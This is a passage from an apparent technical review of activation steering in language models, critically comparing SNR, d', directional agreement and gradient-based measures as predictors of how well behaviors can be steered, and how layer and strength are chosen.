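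They compared three properties that SNR might reflect: how closely the CAA vector matches the true direction, how many features are active at once, and how much the feature directions overlap. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the match to the true direction, −0.33 with the number of active features, and −0.01 with the overlap. Agreement gave almost identical results, while manifold capacity correlated much less strongly with the match, at 0.43. Bhattarai and Alhanai conclude that SNR predicts steerability because it indicates how well the vector has recovered the behavior's direction, not because it measures how crowded the representation is.

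In this setup, however, a high correlation with recovery is close to an arithmetical necessity. The only thing that can pull the CAA vector away from $v_0$ is random variation in the background features, and averaging over $n$ pairs reduces the squared length of that error to $1/n$ of the total variance. The cosine similarity between the CAA vector and the true direction is then about

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{n \cdot \text{SNR}}}.$$

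With 400 pairs, this gives a recovery of 0 at an SNR of 0.0025, 0.71 at 0.005 and 0.87 at 0.01. Recovery depends only on SNR and the number of pairs, so SNR was bound to correlate with it.

Random error of this kind probably explains little of the difference between real behaviors. Even the six least steerable datasets in Braun's study had an average agreement of 0.19, and at that level a vector computed from 250 pairs has a cosine similarity of about 0.95 to the one that unlimited pairs would give. Steering on those behaviors must fail mainly for another reason. The direction the average converges to may not be the one the model uses to choose its answer, or there may be no single such direction.

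The artificial data rule out the first possibility because only the target feature differs consistently between the two classes. In real contrastive pairs, a consistent difference in wording or format can raise SNR, just as it raises agreement. Suppose such a difference adds a component to the steering vector that is perpendicular to the behavior's own component and equally long. The vector's squared length and the SNR both double, but the vector's cosine similarity with the behavior's direction falls from 1 to 0.71. Adding a difference like this to the artificial data would show how often it, rather than the behavior, produces a high SNR.

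## Choosing the layer and strength before calling a behavior unsteerable

Directional agreement and separation help predict how well a behavior steers, but a low score can also come from a bad layer or strength. Robertson and colleagues argue that this is often the cause. They think most concepts have a useful steering vector and differ mainly in how many settings someone has to try before finding one that works. Some concepts respond over a wide range of layers and strengths, while others respond only in a narrow range that a default setting shared across concepts easily misses.

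The choice of layer can decide the outcome. Billa tried to make two small models complete prompts with "Paris" when the right answer was London. Steering at the layer he chose using his score changed the completions of both models, while steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect on either. *TopoSteer* (2026) reports that steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at early layers barely changed its performance. Steering at layer 15 improved it, and steering at some other layers made it worse than no steering.

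Tan and colleagues rarely found a better layer when they tested all of them, so a badly chosen layer doesn't explain their worst multiple-choice results. The case for tuning the layer and strength before calling a behavior unsteerable therefore has to rest mainly on free text, where strength matters more because too much ruins the reply.

### Why replies get worse at high strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, work out what strength does in a simplified language model. Every word belongs to one concept, every prompt contains words from only one concept, and the model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly. Adding a mean-difference vector at strength $\alpha$ then changes the probability of the next word $z$ from $p_0(z)$ to

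$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}.$$

Here $M(z)$ is the word's average log probability after the positive examples minus its average log probability after the negative ones. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \bar M(\alpha),$$

where $\bar M(\alpha)$ is the average of $M$ over all words, weighted by their current probabilities. A word becomes more likely as long as its $M$ is above this average. But the average itself rises with strength, so it eventually overtakes every word except those with the highest $M$. An invented vector for joy shows the effect.

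| Strength | "ecstatic" (M = 3) | "happy" (M = 2) | Neutral words (M = 0) | Joy words in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 11% | 38% | 51% | 49% |
| 2 | 41% | 50% | 9% | 91% |
| 3 | 69% | 31% | 1% | 99% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 0% | 100% |

As steering strength increases, the probability of "happy" rises and then falls, as it would for most joy words in a larger vocabulary. The total probability of joy words only rises, along an S-shaped curve. The text gets worse, though, and at strength 5 it consists almost entirely of the word "ecstatic".

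Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that the model's prediction error grows with the square of the steering strength when the strength is small. There is no linear term because the unsteered model already fits its data as well as possible. A little steering therefore adds almost no error, but doubling the strength roughly quadruples the added error. A score that combines concept presence and coherence rises at first, because concept presence increases more than coherence falls, and drops once concept presence can increase little further.

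In a real transformer, the concept score alone can also fall at high strength. The last step before the logits rescales the activation, so a large enough steering vector outweighs everything else and the output no longer depends on the prompt. The most likely next token may then be a dash or a period instead of a word for the concept. In tests on eleven models, the share of replies showing the concept mostly followed the predicted S-shape, with some dips. The judge in those tests counted any related word, even in nonsense, so requiring a sensible answer would make the fall clearer. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a steep loss of coherence on Qwen3.5-27B, where only 20% of replies passed a coherence threshold at a strength of 3, and 1% did at a strength of 5.

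The theory also implies that no single strength for a concept is best for every prompt, because the strength at which a word's probability peaks depends on how probable the word was before steering.

### Searching where the difference vectors agree

Robertson and colleagues use directional agreement to decide which layers to try. At each layer, they average the cosine similarity over all pairs of a concept's 500 difference vectors (5 instruction pairs times 100 questions). They compute these difference vectors from activations at the last token of the prompt, although the steering vector comes from the reply tokens. Vectors from the reply steer better, but agreement among them usually failed to pick out the best layers.

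As a first check, Robertson and colleagues steered at every fifth layer with strengths of 1, 2 and 3. For the humorous concept on Gemma 3 27B, agreement followed the concept score closely from layer to layer. Over all 20 concepts on that model, they report a correlation of only 0.33, so agreement accounts for about 11% of the variance in the score. That figure may understate how useful agreement is for choosing a layer, since it also covers differences between concepts, and the choice only requires ranking the layers for one concept.

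They then ran a full search on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. An optimizer had 50 trials to find the best combination of layer and strength, using the results so far to propose each new setting. It could choose from nine strengths between 0.5 and 4.5. With Llama's 80 layers, that makes 720 combinations. Keeping only the 15 layers with the highest agreement reduces the number to 135.

The restricted search needed an average of 8.2 trials to reach 95% of the best score it would find, compared with 13.7 for the search over all layers, a reported reduction of 39.8%. At roughly five minutes per trial, this saves less than half an hour per concept. The best score changed by only 0.16 points on average, so a lower best score doesn't explain why the restricted search was faster.

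However, the restriction noticeably lowered the best score for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case. One of these was an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge on Gemma 2 2B. Agreement peaked in early layers, but steering worked best at layers 24 and 25, which the restriction excluded. The restricted search reached 46 to 48 points, and the full search reached 53 to 59.

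Robertson and colleagues treat a low correlation between two agreement profiles as a warning sign for such cases. They compute the profile across layers once from the last prompt token and once from the reply. When the correlation between the two is below 0.2, they search the top 15 layers of each profile, usually 20 to 25 distinct layers in total. Searching these layers reduced the failures from 8 to 4.

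### Does every concept need its own layer?

The best layer seems to depend less heavily on the concept than Robertson and colleagues say. In their list of best settings for Gemma 3 27B, the best layer was between 28 and 31 for 13 of the 20 concepts, while the best strength ranged from 1.5 to 4.75.

Searching one fixed block of 15 layers per model would have found the best layer 88% of the time: for 19 of 20 concepts on Gemma 3 27B (layers 28 to 42), 19 of 20 on Gemma 2 2B (layers 11 to 25), and 15 of 20 on Llama (layers 24 to 38). The 15 layers with the highest agreement included the best layer 75% of the time. The comparison favors the fixed blocks because they were chosen with the best layers already known, and the two percentages may not count best layers in quite the same way. But much of the reduction in search may come simply from skipping layers near the two ends of the model. Robertson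 and colleagues could have settled this by comparing their method with a search over 15 middle layers, but they compared it only with a search over all layers.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) also found, in models that process sound and images as well as text, that the layer where a classifier best detects a concept can differ from the layer where steering works best. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, detection was best at layer 27 and steering at layer 20. Across three architectures, the best steering layer was always between 48% and 74% of the way through the model, while the best detection layer ranged from 29% to 100%. Choosing the layer where a concept is easiest to detect could therefore work less well than following a rule of thumb about depth.

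Separation measures how readable a concept is, but it has also worked well for choosing layers. *Predictable Steering*, a 2026 workshop paper by Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, used d' to identify the best layer for five multiple-choice behaviors on Gemma-2-9B-IT. A later paper by Hundia and colleagues added two models and free text. A full sweep of 22 layers and five strengths took 110 runs per behavior. Steering only at the layer with the highest d' took 5 runs, and trying the top three layers took 15. The table shows the median share of the full sweep's improvement that each shortcut achieved.

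| Test and source of the vector | Highest d' | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the reply | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the reply | 33% | 90% |

The medians don't show that the top three layers sometimes did much worse than the best layer. With vectors from the last prompt token, for example, the top three layers raised Llama's hallucination score from 0.28 to 0.60, but the best layer raised it to 0.97. These experiments also lack a comparison with a fixed default layer, which might have done well, since the best layer was between 11 and 18 in nine of ten cases in the multiple-choice tests on Llama and Qwen.

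Billa checked whether his score predicts the steering effect beyond what depth alone predicts. For factual completions on Gemma-2-2B, both the score and the steering effect rise toward the later layers. Their correlation was 0.78 with all layers pooled, and their partial correlation was 0.51 after controlling for depth. In that setting, measuring the concept itself provides information that a rule about depth misses. The right depth rule also depends on the task, since Billa's completions responded only in late layers, while most of Robertson and colleagues' styles and topics responded best near the middle.

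Even the best layer for a concept may not suit every input. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) chose the best set of layers separately for each input. For most combinations of trait and model, no fixed set worked as well. This comparison favors the separate choices, because the procedure used the correct answer to make them.

Hundia and colleagues tested single inputs by checking which side of the midpoint the steered answer fell on. This test needs a finished answer, so it can't serve as a forecast. In free text, it failed even for vectors with a d' of up to 29. Those vectors came from the last token of the prompt, and good separation there is evidently weak evidence about activations in the reply.

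### Granularity: when the direction changes between questions

Two concepts can have the same agreement and still differ in how well one vector serves them. Robertson and colleagues therefore ask whether difference vectors disagree within a question or between questions. They define the granularity of a concept at layer $\ell$ as

$$G(\ell) = \frac{\gamma(\ell)}{A(\ell)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the average cosine similarity between difference vectors from the same question but different instruction pairs, and $A$ is the average over all pairs of difference vectors. They average $G$ over the layers to get one number per concept.

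Suppose that for a stable concept, any two difference vectors have a cosine of 0.75, whether or not they come from the same question. For a rotating concept, suppose all five vectors from a question point in the same direction, which is 30 degrees to one side of the overall mean for half of the questions and 30 degrees to the other side for the rest. Vectors from two different questions then have a cosine of 1 if the questions are in the same half and 0.5 (the cosine of 60 degrees) if they are not, or about 0.75 on average.

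| Concept | Same question | All pairs | Granularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Rotating | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.33 |

Averaging removes the scatter for the stable concept, so its steering vector has the right direction for every question. Adding more examples doesn't correct the rotating concept's vector, which is 30 degrees off on every question.

Real granularity values run from 0.73 to 1.30, and half of the concepts on Gemma 3 27B are below 1, which the example doesn't explain. This is probably because vectors from the same question always come from different instruction pairs, while a fifth of the comparisons between questions involve the same pair. Shared wording raises $A$ but not $\gamma$, so a low granularity can mean that the wording dominates rather than that the concept is stable. Leaving out comparisons with the same wording would fix this.

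### Difficulty that remains after the search

Across the 60 combinations of model and concept, granularity had a Pearson correlation of 0.44 with the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score, and −0.46 with the best score itself. The first correlation supports the view that some concepts just need more trials. It may even understate how much searching they need, because a search can quickly reach 95% of a low best score without having found much. For an evil persona on Gemma 2 2B, the best score was 55.3, so the target was 52.5, barely above the 50 points that a perfectly coherent reply gets without showing the concept.

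The second figure is harder to reconcile with the thesis. If search were the only obstacle, every concept would score high after the search, and granularity would not predict the result. But the published best scores have rank correlations with granularity of about −0.38, −0.45 and −0.51 within the three individual models, so the relation isn't an artifact of mixing them. A search that stopped too early could produce the same pattern, because narrow peaks are easier to miss. However, the best score for the evil persona on Llama was only 59.9 after up to 50 trials per search and several ways of building the vector.

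Some low scores reflect the scoring method more than the steering. On Gemma 3 27B, the concepts with the lowest best scores were apathy (74.2) and self-deprecation (76.2). Prompting did worse on both, averaging 63.7 and 68.4, because the judge found the prompted replies incoherent. The thesis holds up well on that model, where every concept reached at least 74, but less well on the other two models, where several concepts stayed below 70.

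To find out what limits the hard concepts, Robertson and colleagues split the variation in the direction of the difference vectors into three parts. The question accounted for 42%, the instruction pair for 16%, and the combination of the two for 42%. With 100 questions and only five instruction pairs, the question would account for about 20% even if the variation were pure noise, so its true share is smaller than 42%, though still substantial.

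They then tried to overcome this by building new vectors for eight concepts. Giving less weight to inconsistent instructions changed the score by 0.1 points, and dropping the most inconsistent instruction lowered it by 0.7. Using a vector along the main direction in which questions differ lowered it by 18.8. These three failed attempts don't establish their conclusion that no single vector can overcome the variation between questions, particularly since Xu and colleagues' trained vectors produced exact wording where mean differences had failed.

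Their full workflow, GRACE, deals with the problems that better construction can fix. It widens the search when the two agreement profiles differ, and it can rescale all difference vectors to the same length before averaging so that a few long ones don't dominate. Rescaling helped 12 of 20 concepts on Gemma 3 27B, by up to 6.5 points. GRACE can also drop instruction pairs that point away from the rest, but this passed a small pilot test in only 6 of 60 cases. Robertson and colleagues report that the full workflow beat the standard search in 50 of 60 cases and did worse in none. Part of that advantage probably comes from running several searches, since the best of several tends to beat a single one. Most of the gains were for concepts with low granularity.

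### Changing the tokens behind the vector

Searching over layers and strengths can't fix a vector taken from the wrong tokens. This is why fears looked almost unsteerable in some of the tests that Davarmanesh and colleagues ran on Llama 3.1 8B and mostly steerable in others. Choosing one of four candidate tokens at each of 32 layers gives $4^{32}$ combinations, too many to test.

They therefore use, at each layer, the token that has the highest attention weight on the added instruction, assuming that it carries the most information about the concept. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. This raised the share of successfully steered concepts from 49.3% to 78.2%.

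Davarmanesh and colleagues' second change was to label each positive prompt with the amount of attention from its token to the instruction, which raised the success rate above 90%. An instruction to act afraid of snakes should matter a great deal when the question is about one's greatest fear, but hardly at all when it is about the color of the sky. With ordinary training labels, both prompts count as equally good examples of the concept.

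The third change, choosing layers by how consistently they show unusually high attention to the instruction, mattered less on this model. In a test on 25 concepts, steering layers with high attention worked better than steering layers with low attention, but steering every layer worked best. On Llama 3.3 70B, steering about 70 of the 80 layers worked best, and steering about half of them worked nearly as well.

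On the 8B model, the full method succeeds on about 95% of concepts, roughly 230 more than with the earlier choice of a single fixed token. Those concepts had looked unsteerable because of how the experimenters extracted the vectors. The method steers many layers at once with vectors from a nonlinear learning algorithm, so a single mean-difference vector at one layer may not work as well. The method also needs an instruction for the tokens to attend to, and the standard CAA pairs, which differ only in the answer letter, don't contain one.

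## What activation measurements leave out

Directional agreement and separation both describe activations at the layer where the experimenter adds the steering vector. Neither accounts for the later layers, which turn those activations into an answer. A short formula shows what is missing and suggests a less interesting reason why separation has predicted steering so well in multiple-choice tests.

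### A first-order formula for the effect of steering

Take one test question and treat the propensity $m$ as a function of the activation $a$ at the steered layer. Over a small enough distance, any smooth function is nearly linear, so

$$m(a + \lambda s) - m(a) \approx \lambda\, g \cdot s = \lambda\,\lVert s\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert\cos(s, g).$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the propensity with respect to the activation. It points in the direction in which a small push raises the propensity most, and its length is the number of logits gained per unit of push in that direction. The effect of steering is therefore the product of the steering strength, the length of the steering vector, the length of $g$ (the output's sensitivity), and the cosine of the angle between the steering vector and $g$.

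Agreement, d' and SNR depend on the steering vector and the scatter of the activations around it, but not on $g$. A model can therefore represent a concept clearly and still hardly respond to steering. Suppose activations have two coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 within a class. If the propensity rises by 2 logits per unit of the second coordinate and does not depend on the first, then $g = (0, 2)$.

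| | Concept X | Concept Y |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | (4, 0.1) | (0, 0.5) |
| d' | 8 | 1 |
| SNR | 16 | 0.25 |
| Activations on the wrong side of the midpoint | 0.003% | 31% |
| Cosine with the sensitive direction | 0.025 | 1 |
| Effect at a strength of 1 | 0.2 logits | 1 logit |

A classifier would almost never mistake X for its opposite, but steering moves Y five times as far. Matching Y's effect would take a strength of 5, which pushes the activation 40 standard deviations along the line. In a real model, the text would probably become incoherent before steering reached that strength. A cosine as low as 0.025 is also plausible, since a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with $g$, positive or negative.

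The formula also explains anti-steerable inputs, which separation alone could not. CAA adds the same $s$ on every question, but $g$ varies, and steering has the opposite of its intended effect when the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees. Steerability bias toward one answer letter is the simplest example.

In the simplified language model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, logits change exactly in proportion to the steering strength. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a similar law for the log odds of a concept, but it assumes that the experimenter adds the same direction the model uses to detect the concept. The cosine between the two directions is then always 1, so the derivation can't describe concept X.

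### Vector length as a confounder

Part of the link between agreement and effect size comes from the length of the steering vector. Length affects SNR more directly, because the numerator of SNR is the vector's squared length. Bhattarai and Alhanai steer with the mean difference without rescaling it, so a longer vector raises both SNR and the slope, as three invented behaviors show.

| Vector length | Total variance | SNR | Slope | Slope per unit of length |
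|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.09 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

SNR ranks the slopes perfectly here, even though no vector points in a better direction than any other. d' has the same problem because its numerator is the gap between the means.

For the persona datasets in the two Llama models, squared length alone had rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.44 with steerability, compared with 0.70 and 0.63 for SNR. This makes the case that SNR measures more than length weaker than it would be from the Pearson correlations alone. Those were near zero for squared length, probably because a few extreme lengths distorted them.

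The other component of SNR, the total variance, does not appear in the first-order formula. With all layers pooled, it had rank correlations of −0.30 to −0.59 with steerability. This could mean that separation carries information beyond length, but the correlations may only reflect the difference between late and earlier layers, since activations usually spread out more with depth and steering often works poorly in the last layers.

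If the user will add the raw vector at a strength of 1, its length is part of the effect, so it is appropriate that SNR scores longer vectors higher. Length becomes irrelevant if the user will tune the strength, because doubling the strength has the same effect as doubling the vector's length.

SNR and agreement both need a normalized test, in which every vector has the same length, ideally a fixed fraction of the typical activation's length at its layer. For SNR, the test would measure its correlation with the new slopes. If the correlation stayed near 0.7, separation would suggest that the vector points in a direction the output is sensitive to. If it fell to near zero, SNR would mostly have predicted the size of the push. Where the response is close to linear, Bhattarai and Alhanai could divide each slope by the length of its vector to get a first answer without running the models again.

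Behaviors would still differ in how far they can be steered after such a correction. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scales each vector to unit length and multiplies it by the length of the activation. On Llama-3.1-8B, strengths from −0.2 to 0.2 moved the questionnaire score for extraverted feeling between 39.7 and 92.4 out of 100, while a slightly wider range of strengths moved extraverted thinking only between 69.8 and 81.5. On Qwen3-8B, extraverted thinking had the widest range of the eight traits. Since the relative lengths were equal, the differences must come from the direction, the sensitivity of the output or how much further the score could move on the scale.

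### Bas and Novak's negative result

Bas and Novak report that separation did not predict steering success. Across 50 behaviors in free text, the Pearson correlation between separation and the mean trait score was −0.045 (p = 0.756), and the rank correlation was −0.122. The 95% interval for the Pearson correlation runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which is consistent with a weak relation but not with one as strong as Bhattarai and Alhanai found.

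It is less clear what they correlated. In one place, they describe the predictor as the mean activation difference between positive and negative examples. In their list of analyses, they call it the difference in trait expression between the two sets of training data, and their list of recorded variables also includes trait scores. Neither version is d' or SNR, because neither divides by the spread of the activations.

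The predictor in their regression was probably the difference in trait scores, not the difference in activations. A regression slope equals the correlation times the standard deviation of the outcome divided by that of the predictor. The slope was −0.055 and the correlation was −0.045, so the predictor varied about 0.8 times as much as the steered trait scores. Two scores on the same 0-to-100 scale could easily vary by such similar amounts, but an activation difference has no reason to.

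On that reading, the predictor was a property of the training text. If a judge gives the replies to the pirate prompts 95 for piracy and the replies to the opposite prompts 5, the difference is 90, regardless of the model's activations. The result would then mean that a starker contrast in the training text doesn't improve steering. If the predictor was instead an activation difference, it was roughly the length of the steering vector, and the result would agree with Bhattarai and Alhanai's near-zero Pearson correlation for squared length on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B.

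The studies differ in several other ways.

| | Braun | Bhattarai and Alhanai | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | d' | SNR | Difference not divided by spread |
| Format | Multiple choice | Multiple choice | Free text |
| Steering score | Change in logits | Change in logits | Trait score from a judge |
| Strength | 1 for the mean effect, a range for the slope | A range, for the slope | 1 to 20 |
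| Vector scaling | Raw mean difference | Raw mean difference | No rescaling mentioned |

The steering strengths matter most. For most behaviors in Bas and Novak's data, the trait score fell as the strength rose from 1 to 20, so much of the range lay beyond the best strength. A longer vector reaches that point at a lower strength. If their mean trait score covers the whole range, a longer vector would hurt a behavior's score, although it helps in the multiple-choice studies. The score also measures how strongly a trait appears rather than how much steering changed it, so a trait that Llama shows without steering, such as agreeableness, starts with an advantage.

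Bas and Novak also found that the activation difference shrank as they added training examples, even though steering improved. They regard this as further evidence against separation as a predictor of steering. But noise lengthens a mean difference, and averaging over more examples reduces noise, so a shorter vector can be more accurate. A shorter vector would also tolerate higher steering strengths, as they observed.

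Their result is therefore a good reason not to use raw differences to predict steerability. It is still an open question whether d' or SNR can predict which behaviors steer well in free text.

### Detecting a concept and steering toward it

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) tested detection and steering on 1,036 concepts, each paired with an opposite, such as honesty and deception. Two language models wrote roughly two million short stories in matched pairs. The stories in each pair share a setup but show opposite sides of the contrast. The vector for each concept is the difference between the mean activations on the two sides' stories.

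These vectors detect their concepts almost perfectly. Scherbakov and colleagues measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a random story showing the concept scores higher than a random story showing its opposite. With 128 training stories for the concept and 128 for its opposite, the median AUROC on new stories was 0.985 to 0.997 in three models. It was at least 0.993 for stories whose language, genre or story-writing model was absent from the training data.

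For steering, they gave all vectors the same length relative to the typical activation. A judge then rated each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, on relevance and on fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, and it averaged between 1.18 and 1.27 at each model's best layer and strength. For comparison, a fluent and relevant reply that expresses the concept only awkwardly scores 1.5.

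This comparison exaggerates the gap in two ways. One layer and strength had to serve all the concepts, which lowers the average for those that need other settings. And detection was an easy test, because the two sides of a contrast tend to use different words. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs reached a median AUROC of 0.986 on the English stories. (The vectors don't depend on just a few telltale words, though. Replacing the 30 most distinctive words on each side left eight of ten tested vectors with a cosine of at least 0.94 to the originals.)

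When nearly every concept has an AUROC of about 0.99, AUROC can't indicate which ones will steer well. It varies much more between concepts with only eight stories per side. Correlating these eight-story AUROCs with the steering scores would test whether a normalized measure of separation predicts steering, using 27 times as many concepts as Bhattarai and Alhanai had datasets.

The eight-story vectors also help explain why detection is easier than steering. Their median AUROC was already 0.81 to 0.93, yet two vectors for the same concept from different stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. Many directions can separate two groups, because a detector only needs the groups to fall on different sides of a threshold. Steering, however, depends on how much of the vector lies along $g$.

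A direction may also mostly reflect text the model has already read. At layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, the projection of a token's activation onto a concept's vector correlated at 0.44 with how strongly the preceding words suggested the concept, but at only 0.14 with how strongly the following words did. A record of earlier text is useful for detecting a concept, but later layers don't necessarily use it to choose the next word.

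### Why the best detector can be a poor steering vector

The direction that detects a concept best can differ from the one that steers best, even if the model uses the concept. Suppose an activation is $(c + n, n)$, where $c$ is the concept and $n$ is unrelated noise. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first removes the noise, so the direction $(1, -1)$ detects the concept perfectly. The mean difference points along $(1, 0)$, which leaves the noise in. But if the model's answer depends only on the first coordinate, steering with a vector of length 1 along $(1, -1)$ has only 71% of the effect of one along $(1, 0)$, because part of the vector lies along the second coordinate.

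*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested this trade-off by comparing a series of directions, from a noise-adjusted detector to the plain mean difference, at strengths that caused equal side effects. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best detector was. For sentiment, a direction partway along the series steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference, but this gain shrank or disappeared when the detection and steering tests used matched texts. A direction that classifies well is therefore not reliably a good steering vector, even when it classifies better than the mean difference.

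This may partly explain why Frising and Balcells got weak steering from their Big Five vectors. They fitted the vectors by linear regression to predict trait scores, so the vectors were designed to detect traits. The vectors cleanly separated adjectives that people associate with the high and low ends of each trait. Yet vectors from the last token of the prompt, the position used in the adjective test, did not steer reliably even when the model only had to pick statements from a list. Vectors averaged over the whole prompt did shift those choices.

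The size of the mismatch depends on the behavior. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measured the angle between the best detecting direction and the best controlling one, and found it was close to 0 degrees for format and about 83 degrees for hallucination. By the first-order formula, a push along the detecting direction for hallucination would have 12% of the effect of an equal push along the controlling one. The angle must also depend on how the experimenter finds each direction and on what counts as control, because Bas and Novak's vector raised hallucination scores by more than 60 points relative to prompting.

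Sometimes a model may have no direction that controls a behavior. People often take different risks after a loss on paper than after one they have locked in. *Representation Without Control* (2026) looked for this pattern in language models. A direction at layer 18 of a Gemma model indicated whether an earlier gain or loss was final, even on new kinds of prompt, but adding it did not reliably change the model's choices between risks. The models' unsteered choices did not show the human pattern either. If a model represents a fact but doesn't use it in a decision, a more accurate vector for that fact won't help steer that decision.

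### Measurements that include the output

For a multiple-choice question, an experimenter can compute the missing gradient, since one backward pass through the model gives $g$ at every layer. This is useful when there are many candidate steering vectors, because the same gradient estimates the effect of every vector. With a single vector, it saves nothing over adding the vector at a low strength and measuring the change in the logits. Free text has no single propensity to differentiate, so the experimenter would first have to choose particular words to stand for the behavior.

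Billa avoids the backward pass by using the output layer, where each logit is a dot product between the final activation and the weights for one word. Apart from a rescaling step, $g$ at the last layer is therefore the difference between the weights for the two answers. Billa explains his score's success by arguing that a steering vector has to favor a word when passed through the output layer to make that word more likely. The score probably predicts which concepts steer well because it includes this link to the output, which d' and SNR leave out. However, it needs a target word, and a trait such as sycophancy doesn't have one.

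Scherbakov and colleagues instead estimate what the layers in between do to a vector. Some layers partly cancel a concept's direction, and later ones strengthen it again. They used only activations on the training stories to calculate how much of a push at each layer would survive and grow. The predicted best layer was within one layer of the actual best in all three models, and the predictions' rank correlation with the judged presence of the concept across layers was 0.91 to 0.96. Because the calculation uses medians over 259 concepts, it predicts the best layer for a model but does not rank the concepts.

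### The geometry of sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many features, each with a direction that can serve as a steering vector. Researchers often choose among them based on when the features are active. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), the features that correlate most strongly with a behavior are not the best ones for steering.

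*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives a reason that matches the first-order formula. It scores each feature using the words the feature promotes when passed through the output layer. The input score is high if those words match the text on which the feature is active, and the output score is high if they match what the model writes when steered with the feature. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores steered relatively poorly, even when they looked relevant to the concept.

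In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for a predictor in the autoencoder's weights, which would require no activations. They steered with up to 300 features per model and layer and recorded the lowest strength at which each feature raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They compared that strength with how crowded the feature was, measured by its cosine with the nearest other feature and its average cosine with the nearest 50. The table shows rank correlations among the features that reached the threshold. A negative value means that more crowded features tended to need less strength.

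| Model and layer | Features | Nearest feature | Nearest 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 88 | −0.299 | −0.288 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 73 | −0.425 | −0.512 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 54 | −0.150 | −0.125 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 73 | −0.490 | −0.546 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 54 | −0.409 | −0.327 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 300 | −0.266 | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 300 | −0.163 | −0.220 |

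The relation is moderate in some Gemma layers and weak in Llama, where a correlation of −0.266 explains about 7% of the variation in rank. On Qwen3-8B, there was no relation among the features that responded, and crowded features were more likely not to respond at all. A rule learned on Gemma would therefore favor the wrong features on Qwen. Even on Gemma, crowding was a poor predictor of the actual strength a feature needs, so it can suggest which features to try first but can't replace tuning the strength.

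Khan and colleagues suggest that steering along one feature also activates its neighbors, which helps if the neighbors promote refusal too. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbors of easily steered features were 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbors of hard-to-steer ones. Crowding would then be an indirect sign of alignment between the vector and the output, which is what matters in the formula. The evidence is somewhat circular, because the researchers defined the refusal direction as the average of the features under study, and a feature surrounded by others from that set tends to lie near their average. They had also already discarded features that barely changed the model's output, so the screening did not rely on the weights alone.

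The same mechanism could also give crowded features more side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) applies a first-order formula to all the other features in the autoencoder, and on that view steering a crowded feature is more likely to change things the experimenter wanted to leave alone. Khan and colleagues measured only refusals, so they don't know whether the features that need the least strength also have the most side effects.

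## Forecasting from the first generated tokens

Steering the model briefly can show how its later layers respond to the vector, which measurements taken before steering can't. Fan and colleagues do this with SteerBoost, a predictor trained on the ASTEER replies. After the steered model writes six tokens, SteerBoost forecasts whether the full reply will be under-steered, successful or over-steered. Each forecast covers a single attempt (one combination of prompt, concept and strength), whereas agreement and separation give one number for a whole behavior.

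### Two runs over the same tokens

In the first run, the model generates the six tokens with the steering vector added at the chosen layer. In the second, the unsteered model processes the prompt and those six tokens in a single pass. Because both runs use the same tokens, any difference in activations comes from the steering vector rather than from different wording.

SteerBoost compares the two runs at tokens 1, 2, 4 and 6. For each token, it looks at the steered layer and at the layers 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 15 steps above it, which makes 28 positions. Write $\tilde a$ for the steered activation at one of these positions, $a$ for the unsteered one and $s$ for the steering vector. The two most informative features are

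$$\text{steering affinity} = \cos(\tilde a, s), \qquad \text{deviation alignment} = \cos(\tilde a - a,\, s).$$

Steering affinity measures how closely the steered activation points along the steering vector $s$. Deviation alignment measures how closely the change caused by steering still follows that vector. For example, suppose $s$ is (1, 0) and the steered activation is (3, 4), so the affinity is 0.6. If the unsteered activation was (0, 4), the change is (3, 0) and its alignment is 1. If the unsteered activation was (3, 0), the change is (0, 4) and its alignment is 0. In the second case, the activation already pointed along the vector, and steering pushed it perpendicular to it.

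At the steered layer, the change equals the vector times the strength, so the alignment is always 1 at positive strengths. The alignment is informative only in later layers, which can preserve, cancel or transform the change.

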